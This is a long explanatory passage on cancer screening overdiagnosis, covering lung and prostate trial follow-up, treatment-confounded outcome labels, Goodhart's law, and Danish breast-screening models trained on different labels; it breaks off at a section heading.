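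Brodersen's team suspects that later CT scans in the X-ray group also helped erase the surplus. In 2010, the trial's investigators sent participants the results and told the X-ray group that they might want to discuss CT with a doctor. The investigators had already acknowledged in 2019 that they did not track such scans, but noted that insurers generally did not cover them until 2015. After the trial's screening ended, each group also had only about four new bronchioloalveolar carcinomas a year, which suggests that few participants were having scans.

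Catch-up can take much longer than the average lead time of 3.6 years because some cancers have much longer lead times. The critics overlook this spread when they also argue that the average implies catch-up should have finished much sooner. On an exponential curve with that mean, 29% of progressive cancers would still be undiagnosed after 4.5 years and 6% after ten. The trial's own model gave the same result for cancers other than the slow type, with 94% surfacing within ten years.

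The estimate depends heavily on which trials are included. Brodersen's team estimated 38% overdiagnosis from all five European trials and 49% from the two it judged least biased, the Danish trial and a German one. But the German trial had only three years of follow-up after its last screen, less than the 3.6 years the team considered sufficient. *Screening for lung cancer* (Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues, 2025) included only trials with at least six years of follow-up after screening, which excluded the Danish one. It estimated 7% overdiagnosis (interval −10% to 24%) from the three remaining trials that compared CT with no screening. It also put overdiagnosis in the US trial at 1%, which is the result of dividing the surplus of 20 cancers by all 1,701 in the CT group instead of the 649 found by screening.

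### How long the control group needs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of postscreening follow-up time and participant characteristics*, measured how much of the disagreement comes from timing. They collected 12 estimates from eight randomised trials with 3.8 to 9.3 years of follow-up after screening. The estimates ranged from −27.0%, in a later analysis of the Italian trial, to 67.2%, in the Danish trial. They then fitted a meta-regression, here a line relating each estimate to its length of follow-up, and found that follow-up explained 39.1% of the variation.

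That leaves about 60% for other factors, including chance. The Danish result shows how large their effect can be. The same researchers found that estimates fell by 3.5 percentage points a year in the US trial and 3.9 in the German one. If the Danish estimate fell at the German rate for another five years, it would still be about 48%.

A straight line fitted to the decline would eventually pass below zero, so Li's team fitted exponential-decay curves of the form *a* + *b* × e^(−*ct*) to the US and German trials. Here *a* is the plateau that remains after unlimited follow-up, the *b* term is the part of the estimate that disappears as the control group catches up, and *c* sets how quickly it disappears. The plateaus were 2.2% for the US trial and 9.2% for the German one. By this fit, the US estimate was about 16 percentage points too high at the first analysis and came within one point of its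 final value about nine years after the last screen.

For lung cancer, four or five years of follow-up is too short to estimate overdiagnosis, and nine or ten is probably enough. However, the plateaus are extrapolations, and the American one is also affected by the problem with the X-ray comparison. The estimate from the Dutch-Belgian lung trial also varies with follow-up. It is either 19.7% or 8.9%, depending on how much follow-up the researchers counted.

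Overdiagnosis may be more common in older patients even after long follow-up. In the extended US data, Li and colleagues found that estimates rose from −14.9% among people who joined at ages 55–59 to 21.7% among those who joined at 70–74. The negative figure shows how noisy these subgroup estimates are, but overdiagnosis should rise with age because older people are more likely to die of other causes before a cancer harms them.

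Ten years of follow-up is not enough for every cancer. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* says that breast trials should ideally run for more than two decades and never screen the control group. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that the surplus in a British prostate trial was still falling after 15 years. Hilary Robbins, one of Li's co-authors, leads a project to repeat the lung analysis for breast, bowel, prostate and ovarian screening. CDAS, a US government cancer data service, describes the project in *Overdiagnosis and alternative endpoints in cancer screening trials (OVERCAST)*.

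### What goes wrong after a very long wait

Waiting longer reduces the error from lead time but introduces dilution. Once screening stops, new cancers arise in both groups, and the earlier scans have no effect on most of them. These cancers add similar numbers to each group and make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

In the first 6.5 years of the US trial, 457 people in the CT group and 550 in the X-ray group died of lung cancer, so the CT group's death rate was 17% lower. Over roughly the next six years, another 690 people in the CT group and 686 in the X-ray group died of it. The CT group still had 89 fewer deaths in total, close to the earlier difference of 93, but the reduction in the death rate had shrunk to 8% and was only borderline significant. Someone who saw only the final percentage might wrongly conclude that the benefit had worn off.

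Kaaks, Cortés-Ibáñez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Lung Cancer Screening by Sex and Tumor Histology*, report the same thing in the combined Italian and German trials. The CT group's lung cancer death rate was 30% lower four years after the last screen and 24% lower after eight, although the difference between the groups grew from 24 deaths to 30.

Dilution also affects overdiagnosis. If screening produces 75 harmless cancers, that is an 8% surplus over the 969 cancers in the X-ray group at the first analysis but only 4% over the 1,681 at the second. The excess-incidence estimator avoids this bias because it divides by the 649 screen-detected cancers, a number that stays fixed. But its estimate still becomes noisier, because chance could move the surplus by about 89 cancers in either direction at the first analysis and by about 114 at the second.

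One remedy is to ignore cancers that arose too late for screening to have affected them. The US researchers counted only deaths from cancers diagnosed within six years of joining the trial, when the two groups' cancer totals (excluding the slow type) no longer differed significantly. There were 578 such deaths in the CT group and 646 in the other, a reduction of 11%. But the six-year cutoff is a judgement, since the CT group still had 7% more cancers at that point.

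The estimated balance of harm and benefit also depends on the date of the analysis. In 2014 Patz's team calculated 1.38 overdiagnosed cancers for each lung cancer death prevented. The extended counts show 20 extra cancers and 89 fewer deaths, or about 0.2 extra cancers per death prevented. Brodersen's team, relying mainly on the Danish and German trials for overdiagnosis, estimated about three.

### Labels with a date

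The first US estimate was correct as a statement about a limited period. The Hospitalist's *CT lung screen plagued by 18% overdiagnosis* quotes Patz and his colleagues, who wrote that the overdiagnosed participants would otherwise have had no lung cancer diagnosis or treatment "at least for the next 5 years". A developer who labels these participants' cancers "harmless" leaves out that time limit.

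Suppose a developer could follow untreated tumours and label as harmless every one that caused no symptoms within five years. With the lead times used in the earlier example, 32 of every 100 screen-detected cancers would get that label, and 22 of those 32 would be progressive. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to recognise tumours that cause no symptoms for five years. Adding more patients with the same follow-up would make it better at this, but not at identifying cancers that are actually harmless. As with the early neuroblastoma labels, its test score would look fine because the test cases would have the same errors. If doctors used it to decide which cancers to leave untreated, they would leave more than twice as many progressive cancers untreated as harmless ones.

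*Development and Validation of a Multivariable Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model* describes a model that predicts whether lung cancer will be diagnosed one to four years after the last screen. It used data from 22,229 participants in the US trial, 298 of whom were diagnosed in that period. This label is sensible for deciding how soon someone needs another scan. But a person whose slow tumour was found in the sixth year is labelled cancer-free, so a low score is no evidence about that person's longer-term risk.

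The age of a label matters more for some tumours than for others. A developer who used the trial in 2014 to estimate overdiagnosis by tumour type would have got 79% for bronchioloalveolar carcinoma and 8% (45 / 554) for all other types. Five years later, the estimate for bronchioloalveolar carcinoma still held, but the surplus of other types had vanished. The 2014 data alone would not have shown which figure would last, although a model of lead times could have given a good hint. Waiting for the answer also meant that by 2019 the best evidence on harmless lung cancers came from scans more than a decade old and included a diagnosis that pathologists no longer made.

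## Prostate screening: lives saved, harmless cancers found, and treatment in between

Prostate screening takes even longer to judge than lung screening, because a blood test can detect some prostate cancers a decade or more before they cause symptoms. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made in the prostate. Cancer can raise the level, but so can infection, inflammation and benign enlargement of the prostate, according to the University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study*. In the trials described here, a high reading led to a needle biopsy.

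The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer began in 1993 and ran in eight countries. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that researchers invited 72,888 men aged 55 to 69 for repeated PSA tests, usually every four years, and did not invite another 89,348. Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues (2019), in *A 16-yr Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening*, report that 28% of the men who took part had at least one high reading. Only about a quarter of the 20,000 biopsies found cancer. The main results leave out France, where fewer than half of the invited men came for testing.

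*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025), the final joint analysis, reports that after a median follow-up of 23 years, the death rate from prostate cancer was 13% lower in the screening group (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). Prostate cancer killed 1.4% of the screening group and 1.6% of the control group, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. *Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years* (Scheerders) reports that screening also led to 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men.

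The screening group had about twice as many low-risk cancers as the control group, as Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* notes. But it also had about a third fewer advanced, incurable cancers, a result *Bracing for the Flood* (2026) cites. PSA screening therefore catches some dangerous cancers in time, something the urine test for neuroblastoma apparently did not do.

### The same trial at 9, 11, 13, 16 and 23 years

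When the researchers first reported in 2009, doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. That report used all the available follow-up, a median of nine years. Hugosson's team later recalculated the result with every man's follow-up cut off at exactly nine years, so the table has two nine-year rows.

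| Follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer death rate | Extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited | Deaths averted per 1,000 men invited | Men invited per death averted | Extra diagnoses per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years (2009 report) | 20% | 34 | 0.7 | 1,410 | 48 |
| 9 years (recalculated) | 16% | 39 | 0.5 | 1,947 | 76 |
| 11 years | 22% | 35 | 1.0 | 962 | 34 |
| 13 years | 21% | 35 | 1.35 | 742 | 26 |
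| 16 years | 20% | 31 | 1.8 | 570 (restated in 2025 as 628) | 18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 27 | 2.2 | 456 | 12 |

The 12 diagnoses in the last column are in addition to those that doctors would have made without screening. News reports often miss this and say that screening prevented one death for every 12 men diagnosed.

Between the recalculated nine-year result and the 23-year result, the number of extra diagnoses per death averted fell from 76 to 12. Extra diagnoses fell by about a third as more cancers were diagnosed in the control group. Deaths averted more than quadrupled, because prostate cancer usually takes many years to kill. The rise in deaths averted mattered much more. If only the extra diagnoses had changed, the ratio would still be about 53.

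The estimate of overdiagnosis from prostate screening fell with longer follow-up because lead time had inflated the earlier estimates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, Matthew Hobbs of the charity Prostate Cancer UK concluded that overdiagnosis itself had fallen, but a man who had surgery for a harmless cancer in 1998 was no better off in 2025.

The percentage reduction in deaths fell from about 20% to 13%. Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) says the effect starts to fade once screening stops and largely disappears within nine years. Later deaths dilute the difference between the groups, as they did in the lung trials. Some men in the control group also had PSA tests outside the trial, which would make screening look less effective than it is.

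Even with 162,000 men, the trial was too small to show whether screening changes overall mortality. Chance could move the difference in overall death rates by about 0.5 percentage points in either direction, and screening averted prostate cancer deaths in 0.22% of the men. Sensible Medicine objects that overall mortality was the same in both groups, with 49% of the men in each dying of other causes, and concludes that detecting prostate cancer does not prolong life, but a trial of this size cannot show that.

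The results also varied between countries. *Comparison of the Swedish and Finnish Centers in the European Randomized Study* followed men for about 16 years. In Gothenburg, screening raised the rate of diagnosis by 44% and lowered the prostate cancer death rate by 36%. In Finland, it raised the rate of diagnosis by 21% and lowered the death rate by only 2%. About three-quarters of the invited men attended in both places, but Gothenburg tested them every two years and Finland every four. More intensive screening may increase both benefit and overdiagnosis, though two centres are too few to establish this.

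### How many of the cancers were harmless

Monique Roobol, who led the final analysis, estimates that about half of the extra diagnoses were overdiagnosis (Urology Times, *ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening*, 2025). The other half would be due to lead time. That is plausible because the median follow-up after the last screen was only eight years (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, 2026).

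Brentnall's team analysed a British trial of a single PSA test, with a median of 15 years of follow-up. The excess incidence equalled about 80% of the screen-detected cancers after five years, 40% after ten and 12% after 15. The team then accounted for the risk of dying from something else. If screening found a man's cancer at 50, there was a 16% chance that doctors would not otherwise have diagnosed it within 15 years. The chance was 32% at 70 and 58% at 80.

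The European figures lead to a similar estimate. The screening tests found about 68 cancers per 1,000 men invited. If half of the 27 extra cancers diagnosed were harmless, then about 20 of every 100 screen-detected cancers were harmless. Brentnall's team also estimates 20% for a man of 59. For every 100 screen-detected cancers, screening averted about three deaths from prostate cancer within 23 years. Most of the other 77 or so men had progressive cancers. Early detection had not changed whether these men died of the disease, but it spared some of them advanced cancer.

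Only slightly more than half of the participants had died, so longer follow-up would improve these estimates, but there will be no further joint analysis. In three countries the researchers had randomised men without asking for consent, which was legal in 1993, and European privacy law now prevents them from sharing those men's individual data, as Roobol explains in UroToday's *ERSPC 23-Year Update* (2025). The national teams will keep following their own participants separately.

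### When a cure makes a cancer look harmless

A developer training a program to pick out dangerous cancers from scans and biopsies could use the 23 years of follow-up to label each case by whether the man died of prostate cancer. A biopsy result is a weaker label because it counts harmless and lethal cancers alike. But doctors treated many of these men and cured some of them, so the death label would miss dangerous cancers that were cured.

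In a hypothetical group of 100 men with screen-detected prostate cancer, ten have cancers that would kill them without treatment, and 90 have harmless ones. All 100 have surgery, which cures six of the ten lethal cancers. The other four men die of prostate cancer, so the developer labels four cancers dangerous and 96 harmless, including the six lethal ones that surgery cured.

Now compare two programs. Program A flags all ten lethal cancers, and program B flags only the four that surgery could not cure.

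| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer deaths correctly predicted | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Apparent false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Deaths if doctors operate only on flagged men | 4 | 10 |

When scored by the death label, B makes no errors and A raises six false alarms. But if doctors relied on B, they would operate on the four men whom surgery cannot save, and the six it could save would die untreated.

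Training could produce something like program B if curable cancers look different from incurable ones, for example because they are smaller. If the two kinds look the same, the program would give all ten men a 40% risk of death, which would understate the danger but still rank them above the men with harmless cancers. The label becomes less accurate as treatment improves. If surgery cured nine of the ten, only one cancer would be labelled dangerous, and more records from the same hospitals would repeat the error. This distortion of an outcome label by treatment given before the outcome was recorded is called confounding by intervention.

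The developer could train only on untreated men, but these men differ from those whom doctors treat. Brentnall's team describes a study that would avoid this problem, in which researchers would test and biopsy men, keep the results from them, and see who dies without ever being diagnosed. As the team says, this would be unethical. Researchers can, however, randomise how much treatment men receive after diagnosis.

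### What the ProtecT trial adds

In the British ProtecT trial (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023), 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test between 1999 and 2009. Doctors found cancer that appeared confined to the prostate in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 of these men agreed to be randomly assigned to active monitoring, surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy. Monitoring meant a PSA test every three months in the first year and every 6 to 12 months after that. If a patient's PSA level rose by at least half within a year, or if he or his doctor was worried, they reviewed whether to treat the cancer.

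| After a median of 15 years | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Developed metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

At the monitoring group's death rate, about 17 men in the surgery group would have died instead of 12, so immediate surgery saved about five. Even that difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 69% lower death rate with surgery to a 39% higher one.

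In ProtecT, about 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, 55% within ten and 61% by the end of follow-up. The trial therefore compared immediate treatment with a mix of delayed treatment and no treatment, so it does not show what happens to men who never have treatment.

This also helps to reconcile ProtecT with the European trial. Early diagnosis can save lives even if immediate treatment adds little, because doctors could still treat the monitored men if their cancer grew. Men in the European control group could not be monitored or treated until symptoms or an outside test led to a diagnosis.

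Later treatment is an unreliable sign that a cancer was progressive. Hamdy's team warns that many monitored men switched to treatment in the early years without evidence that their cancer had grown, probably because they or their doctors were anxious. A more informative group is the 133 monitored men (24%) who were alive at the end of follow-up and had received no treatment for their cancer. Doctors would have classed 17 of them as intermediate or high risk at diagnosis. Some of the 133 may still develop symptoms, so even after 15 years it is too early to call all their cancers harmless.

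Metastases are another possible label, since they are more common than deaths and appear sooner. Monitoring roughly doubled the number of metastases without clearly increasing deaths. Of the men whose cancer had spread by the ten-year analysis, three of 22 in the monitoring group had died of it by 15 years, compared with two of eight after surgery and seven of ten after radiotherapy. Hamdy's team therefore questions whether metastasis can stand in for death in these patients. But the numbers are tiny, and some men lived 10 to 20 years after their cancer spread, so a difference in deaths could still emerge.

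The trial also showed the limits of expert grading. Of the 104 men who developed metastases, 53 had started in the lowest of the five grades that pathologists use for prostate cancer. The grade was still informative, since about 4% of the men in the lowest grade developed metastases, compared with 14% of the others. But 77% of all the men were in the lowest grade, so about half of the metastases occurred there despite the lower risk. Some biopsies had also missed the worst part of the tumour. Among men who had surgery within a year, pathologists raised the grade in about a third after examining the removed prostate.

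### MRI and active surveillance

Doctors can reduce the harm of overdiagnosis without knowing exactly which cancers are harmless. In active surveillance, for example, they check a low-risk cancer regularly and treat it only if it seems to be progressing. Brentnall's team reports that only about 8% of men diagnosed with low-risk prostate cancer in England and Wales had surgery or radiotherapy in 2021. Some of the others may have treatment later, as most of the monitored men in the ProtecT trial did.

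Doctors can also do an MRI scan after a high PSA reading. If the scan looks normal, the man can often avoid a biopsy, and if it doesn't, the doctor can aim the needle at the suspicious area. Brentnall's team cites randomised trials in which such additional tests reduced the number of low-grade cancers found. The University of Gothenburg is running a trial of MRI in about 37,000 men.

Nobody has yet shown that screening with MRI prevents as many deaths. Derek Rosario, an adviser to the UK National Screening Committee, told the Science Media Centre in October 2025 that there were no outcome data on this. Roobol says that only one of the newer screening trials, in Finland, will measure deaths from prostate cancer, while the others use outcomes available sooner, such as how many higher-grade cancers they find. The British trial TRANSFORM, with £42 million from Prostate Cancer UK, was due to start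 in 2026.

The surgeon Ben Lamb says in the same set of reactions that medical practice has already changed by the time long-term results arrive. The European trial used neither MRI nor today's surveillance, so its 12 extra diagnoses per death averted may overstate the harm of a modern programme. Roobol argues that countries should start introducing screening and study how it works in practice, because there will always be a newer test to wait for.

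Neither MRI nor surveillance removes overdiagnosis, and Roobol would prefer screening not to find low-risk cancers. Surveillance does produce records of untreated cancers, which developers lack. But doctors mostly choose men for surveillance whose cancers look safe, and they treat cancers that start to grow. A program trained on these records would learn little about what happens to dangerous-looking cancers without treatment.

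## Danish breast-cancer models: two training labels, equal accuracy, twice the overdiagnosis

Developers who can't wait decades for death records usually train on confirmed cancer instead. The score of such a model estimates the chance of a confirmed cancer, which is the sum of two other chances:

P(confirmed cancer | *x*) = P(progressive | *x*) + P(harmless | *x*)

Here *x* is the model's input, such as a scan or a medical history. Screening can help only people with progressive cancers, and not all of them, so the target depends only on the first term, but training gives both terms the same weight.

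### When the two terms diverge

Adding the two terms doesn't change the ranking if they rise and fall together. If 30% of cancers were harmless in every type of patient, someone with twice the score would also have twice the chance of a progressive cancer. The ranking can go wrong when the harmless share differs between people. Suppose one woman has a 4% chance of a progressive cancer and a 1% chance of a harmless one, and another has chances of 2% and 6%. The model scores them at 5% and 8% and ranks the second woman higher, although the first is twice as likely to have a cancer that would hurt her. More data can't correct this, because 5% and 8% are the true chances of a confirmed cancer.

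The score is least informative about how dangerous a lesion is when the model is most confident that the lesion is cancer. Two lesions that the model classifies as cancer with certainty both score 100%, even if one has a 90% chance of being progressive and the other only 10%.

The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of confirmed cancers that a model finds. Suppose a screened population has 100 lesions that pathologists would confirm as cancer, and 40 are progressive while 60 are harmless.

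| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive cancers found (of 40) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Harmless cancers found (of 60) | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 75% | 45% |
| Harmless share of the cancers found | 40% | 60% | 11% |

If models A and B find the same 30 progressive cancers, B's much higher sensitivity helps nobody and gives 25 more people a diagnosis they did not need. Model C has the lowest sensitivity of the three but finds every progressive cancer. Of the 50 cancers that A misses, 40 are harmless, so if all 50 are equally easy to learn to detect, four-fifths of any gain in sensitivity will be overdiagnosis.

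Part of the predictive power of some familiar risk factors may come from the harmless term. Men whose fathers or brothers had prostate cancer have more PSA tests, and more tests find more cancers. Suppose 10% of men, with or without a family history, have a cancer that testing would find, and doctors test 60% of men with a family history and 40% of the others. Doctors will then record cancer in 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, so family history will appear to raise the risk by half. *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (Sharvit and Mandel, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the true risk is identical. It also describes a feedback loop in which each new diagnosis gives more relatives a family history, which leads to more testing.

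The overdiagnosis researcher Gilbert Welch calls such a risk factor "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors, study says*. The article cites a 2016 study that found earlier estimates had overstated the effect of family history on prostate cancer risk by nearly half. Similarly, Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* reports that women in the best-educated and wealthiest fifth of American communities are twice as likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer, but also have easier access to mammograms. A model that used income or family history to predict diagnoses would partly be predicting how much screening people had received.

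### Goodhart's law

Model B is a case of proxy optimization, since its score improves without any improvement in the target. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The causal and adversarial forms require someone to interfere with the measure or its causes, while the regressional and extremal forms require only selection for high scores.

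In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, people who score 4 points above average will be only about 2 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this happens with any inexact measure. In a cancer model, the harmless term corresponds to the error.

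In the extremal form, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. When doctors found nearly all cancers through symptoms, "confirmed cancer" was a reliable sign of progressive disease. A detector that finds much smaller lesions picks up cases for which no one had checked that relationship.

Whether more optimization hurts depends on the distribution of the error, especially on how common very large errors are. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* compares two cases. With a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. Two moderately high values are therefore more likely than one enormous one, so a very high score usually reflects both a high goal and a high error, and the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, so that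 extreme values are far more common for the error, nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors, and the average goal among those selected falls back to what it would have been without selection.

That analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal, in which case selection never does worse than choosing at random. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption. For normal distributions, they find that the expected goal changes by (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) for each extra point of the proxy, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. They study the case in which the goal varies more than the error, where this ratio is always positive. But if the error varies more and tends to be high where the goal is low, the ratio can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* =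 −1.5, each extra point of the proxy lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point.

Cancer probabilities can't exceed 100%, so results about unlimited tails don't apply directly. The same reversal can still happen, as in this invented population of 1,000 people.

| Group | People | Chance of progressive cancer | Chance of harmless cancer | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 50% | 55% |
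| 2 | 200 | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| 3 | 700 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

If doctors examine everyone, they find progressive cancer in 7% of people. If they examine only the 300 people with the highest scores, they find it in 22%, so the model is useful. If they examine only the top 100, they find it in 5%, which is worse than choosing people at random. The share with any confirmed cancer rises from 14% to 42% to 55% across the same three groups, so a developer who tracked only that share would see the results improve each time the search narrowed.

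Such reversals are common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained programs on imperfect proxies in simple simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid. In 19.3% of the experiments, increasing optimization first improved performance on the true goal and then worsened it.

Whether optimizing a proxy makes things worse also depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, which compete for limited resources. Maximizing happiness alone produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if the world starts with 2 units of each, the total rises slightly. Similarly, a screening model trained on a poor label might be better than no screening but worse than a simple rule based on age.

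### Two models from the same Danish records

Most Danish women aged 50 to 69 had no organised breast screening until a national programme reached them between 2007 and 2010. Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues used this rollout to compare two training labels in *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy* (working paper, first issued 2022; latest version January 2024).

The researchers used national health records from 2004 to 2019 for 973,310 women with no previous invasive breast cancer, excluding regions that already had screening. They randomly assigned half of the women to training and half to evaluation. They built and tested the models on 441,515 women who attended screening in 2009 or 2010. Each model received a woman's age, whether her mother had had invasive cancer, whether and when she had given birth, and 581 variables describing her medical visits, procedures and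 prescriptions over the previous five years. The inputs included no mammograms because the models were meant for selecting who should have one.

Both models were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They differed in the label.

- **Invasive tumour:** the screen led to a diagnosis of a cancer that had grown into the surrounding breast tissue.
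- **Abnormal mammogram:** the screen looked suspicious, whatever later tests found.

The second label is available at once and needs no biopsy, but it includes false positives as well as cancers. After the rollout, there were 714 abnormal results per 100,000 women a year and only 311 invasive cancers, some of which doctors found outside screening, so most abnormal results did not lead to an invasive cancer.

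The AUC was 0.629 for the invasive-tumour model and 0.625 for the abnormal-mammogram model, compared with 0.583 for predicting invasive tumours from age alone. Each AUC measures how well a model predicts its own label, so the two models' similar AUCs don't show that they are equally good at any one task. Neither AUC measures how well a model finds women with progressive cancers.

Even a weak predictor can improve on an age limit. If Denmark had raised the starting age by three years, the programme would have missed 10.1% of the invasive tumours it found. If it had instead cut the same number of screens from the women whom the invasive-tumour model ranked lowest, it would have missed 7.5%. The tumours missed under the second policy were no larger on average. This analysis treats every invasive tumour as worth finding, so the researchers needed another way to estimate benefit and overdiagnosis.

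### From tumour size to overdiagnosis

The method, which follows earlier work by Welch and others, sorts tumours into small and large, with the dividing line at 2 centimetres in diameter. If screening catches dangerous tumours early, doctors should find more small tumours and, in later years, fewer large ones. If the extra small tumours greatly outnumber the missing large ones, many of the small ones would presumably never have grown large.

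After the programme began, diagnoses of small tumours rose by 99 per 100,000 women a year, and diagnoses of large tumours fell by 41. The researchers treat 41 of the extra small tumours as large tumours caught early and the other 58 as overdiagnosed. Dividing 58 by 99 gives a programme-wide overdiagnosis rate of 59%.

They then repeated the calculation for the women each model placed in the higher-risk half. No programme had used the models to choose whom to invite, so the researchers worked out retrospectively what had happened to the women each model would have chosen.

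| Per 100,000 women a year | All women | High risk, invasive-tumour model | High risk, abnormal-mammogram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumours before screening | 131 | 197 | 158 |
| Change in large tumours | −41 | −79 | −54 |
| Change in small tumours | +99 | +117 | +137 |
| Extra small tumours minus large tumours avoided | 58 | 38 | 83 |
| Estimated overdiagnosis | 59% | 32% | 61% |

For each large tumour that screening prevented, it overdiagnosed about 0.5 women in the group chosen by the invasive-tumour model and 1.5 in the group chosen by the abnormal-mammogram model. On this measure, choosing women by abnormal-mammogram risk was no better than screening everyone. The estimated overdiagnosis rate was 61% in that model's higher-risk half and 54% in its lower-risk half. The invasive-tumour model was much more useful for choosing whom to screen, with rates of 32% in its higher-risk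 half and 72% in its lower-risk half.

Daysal and colleagues also report that large tumours fell by 31% among high-risk women under the first model and 16% under the second. These figures exclude a fall equal to that among low-risk women. The total falls were 40% (79 of 197) and 34% (54 of 158). The choice of label therefore affected the percentage of large tumours prevented much less than 31% and 16% suggest, and most of its apparent effect was on overdiagnosis.

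Cancer deaths do not clearly distinguish the two models either, because they fell by about half in both high-risk groups. The researchers put little weight on deaths because breast cancer treatment improved during the same years, perhaps especially for the larger tumours that high-risk women tend to have.

They also used a computer simulation of tumour growth to ask whether high-risk women should start screening earlier. In the simulation, inviting high-risk women from age 40 and everyone else from 50 reduced large tumours by 15%, almost as much as inviting everyone from 40. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about tumour growth, because Denmark had no screening programme for women in their forties to check it against.

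### Why 59% is probably too high

The study compares women before and after the programme began, rather than women randomly assigned to screening or no screening. The researchers must therefore assume that tumour rates would have stayed the same without screening, and their baseline covers only about four years. Even a modest underlying trend would change the estimate a lot. If other causes had raised the rates of small and large tumours by 10%, screening would account for only 86 of the extra small tumours and would have prevented 54 large ones, and estimated overdiagnosis would fall to just under 40%. An underlying fall of 10% would raise it to about 75%.

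Lead time is a more predictable source of error. The data include women only up to age 69. If screening finds a tumour at 68 that would have caused symptoms at 71, the data include the extra diagnosis at 68 but not the resulting drop in diagnoses at 71. Women also turn 50 every year, and their first screen finds the tumours that have accumulated. Leaving out the rollout years of 2007 to 2010 therefore does not remove the error, and it lowers the estimate only from 59% to 57%.

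Other Danish data show how large this effect can be. Copenhagen began screening in 1991 and the county of Funen in 1993, up to 17 years before the rest of the country. *Breast cancer mortality and overdiagnosis after implementation of population-based screening in Denmark* (Lynge, Beau and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in breast cancer diagnoses in these two areas with the change elsewhere in Denmark, and followed women past screening age.

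| Stage | Diagnoses compared with expected, Copenhagen | Diagnoses compared with expected, Funen |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | +106% | +84% |
| Later screens | +4% | +14% |
| First four years after screening age | −20% | −33% |
| Next four years | −9% | −22% |
| Eight years or more after screening age | −1% | −2% |

Daysal's data contain only the first two stages. Lynge and colleagues found only 2.3% more cancers than expected over the whole period, from the first invitation to at least eight years after screening age. They calculate that about 6–7% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed.

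That figure and the 59% have different denominators. Lynge's team divides by all the cancers that screening found, while Daysal's team divides only by the increase in small tumours. Dividing Daysal's surplus of 58 by the 261 invasive cancers diagnosed per 100,000 women before screening gives a closer comparison. The excess is then 22%, still far above 2.3%.

Lynge's estimate is uncertain as well. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% fewer cancers than expected to 8% more, so overdiagnosis could be a little over 20% of screen-detected cancers. The estimate also covers only women whom the programme first invited in their late fifties or sixties, because younger women could not yet be followed for long enough. Other researchers estimated 48% from Danish data, using a method that Lynge's team considers flawed. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*, reports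 an American estimate of about 15% of screen-detected cancers.

Daysal's study also misses some overdiagnosis because it counts only invasive cancers. It leaves out ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Many of these cases would never become invasive, and Lynge's count includes them. Even so, the 59% is better read as a short-term surplus that includes both harmless tumours and early diagnoses than as the share of women with harmless cancers.

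### How far the comparison between labels holds

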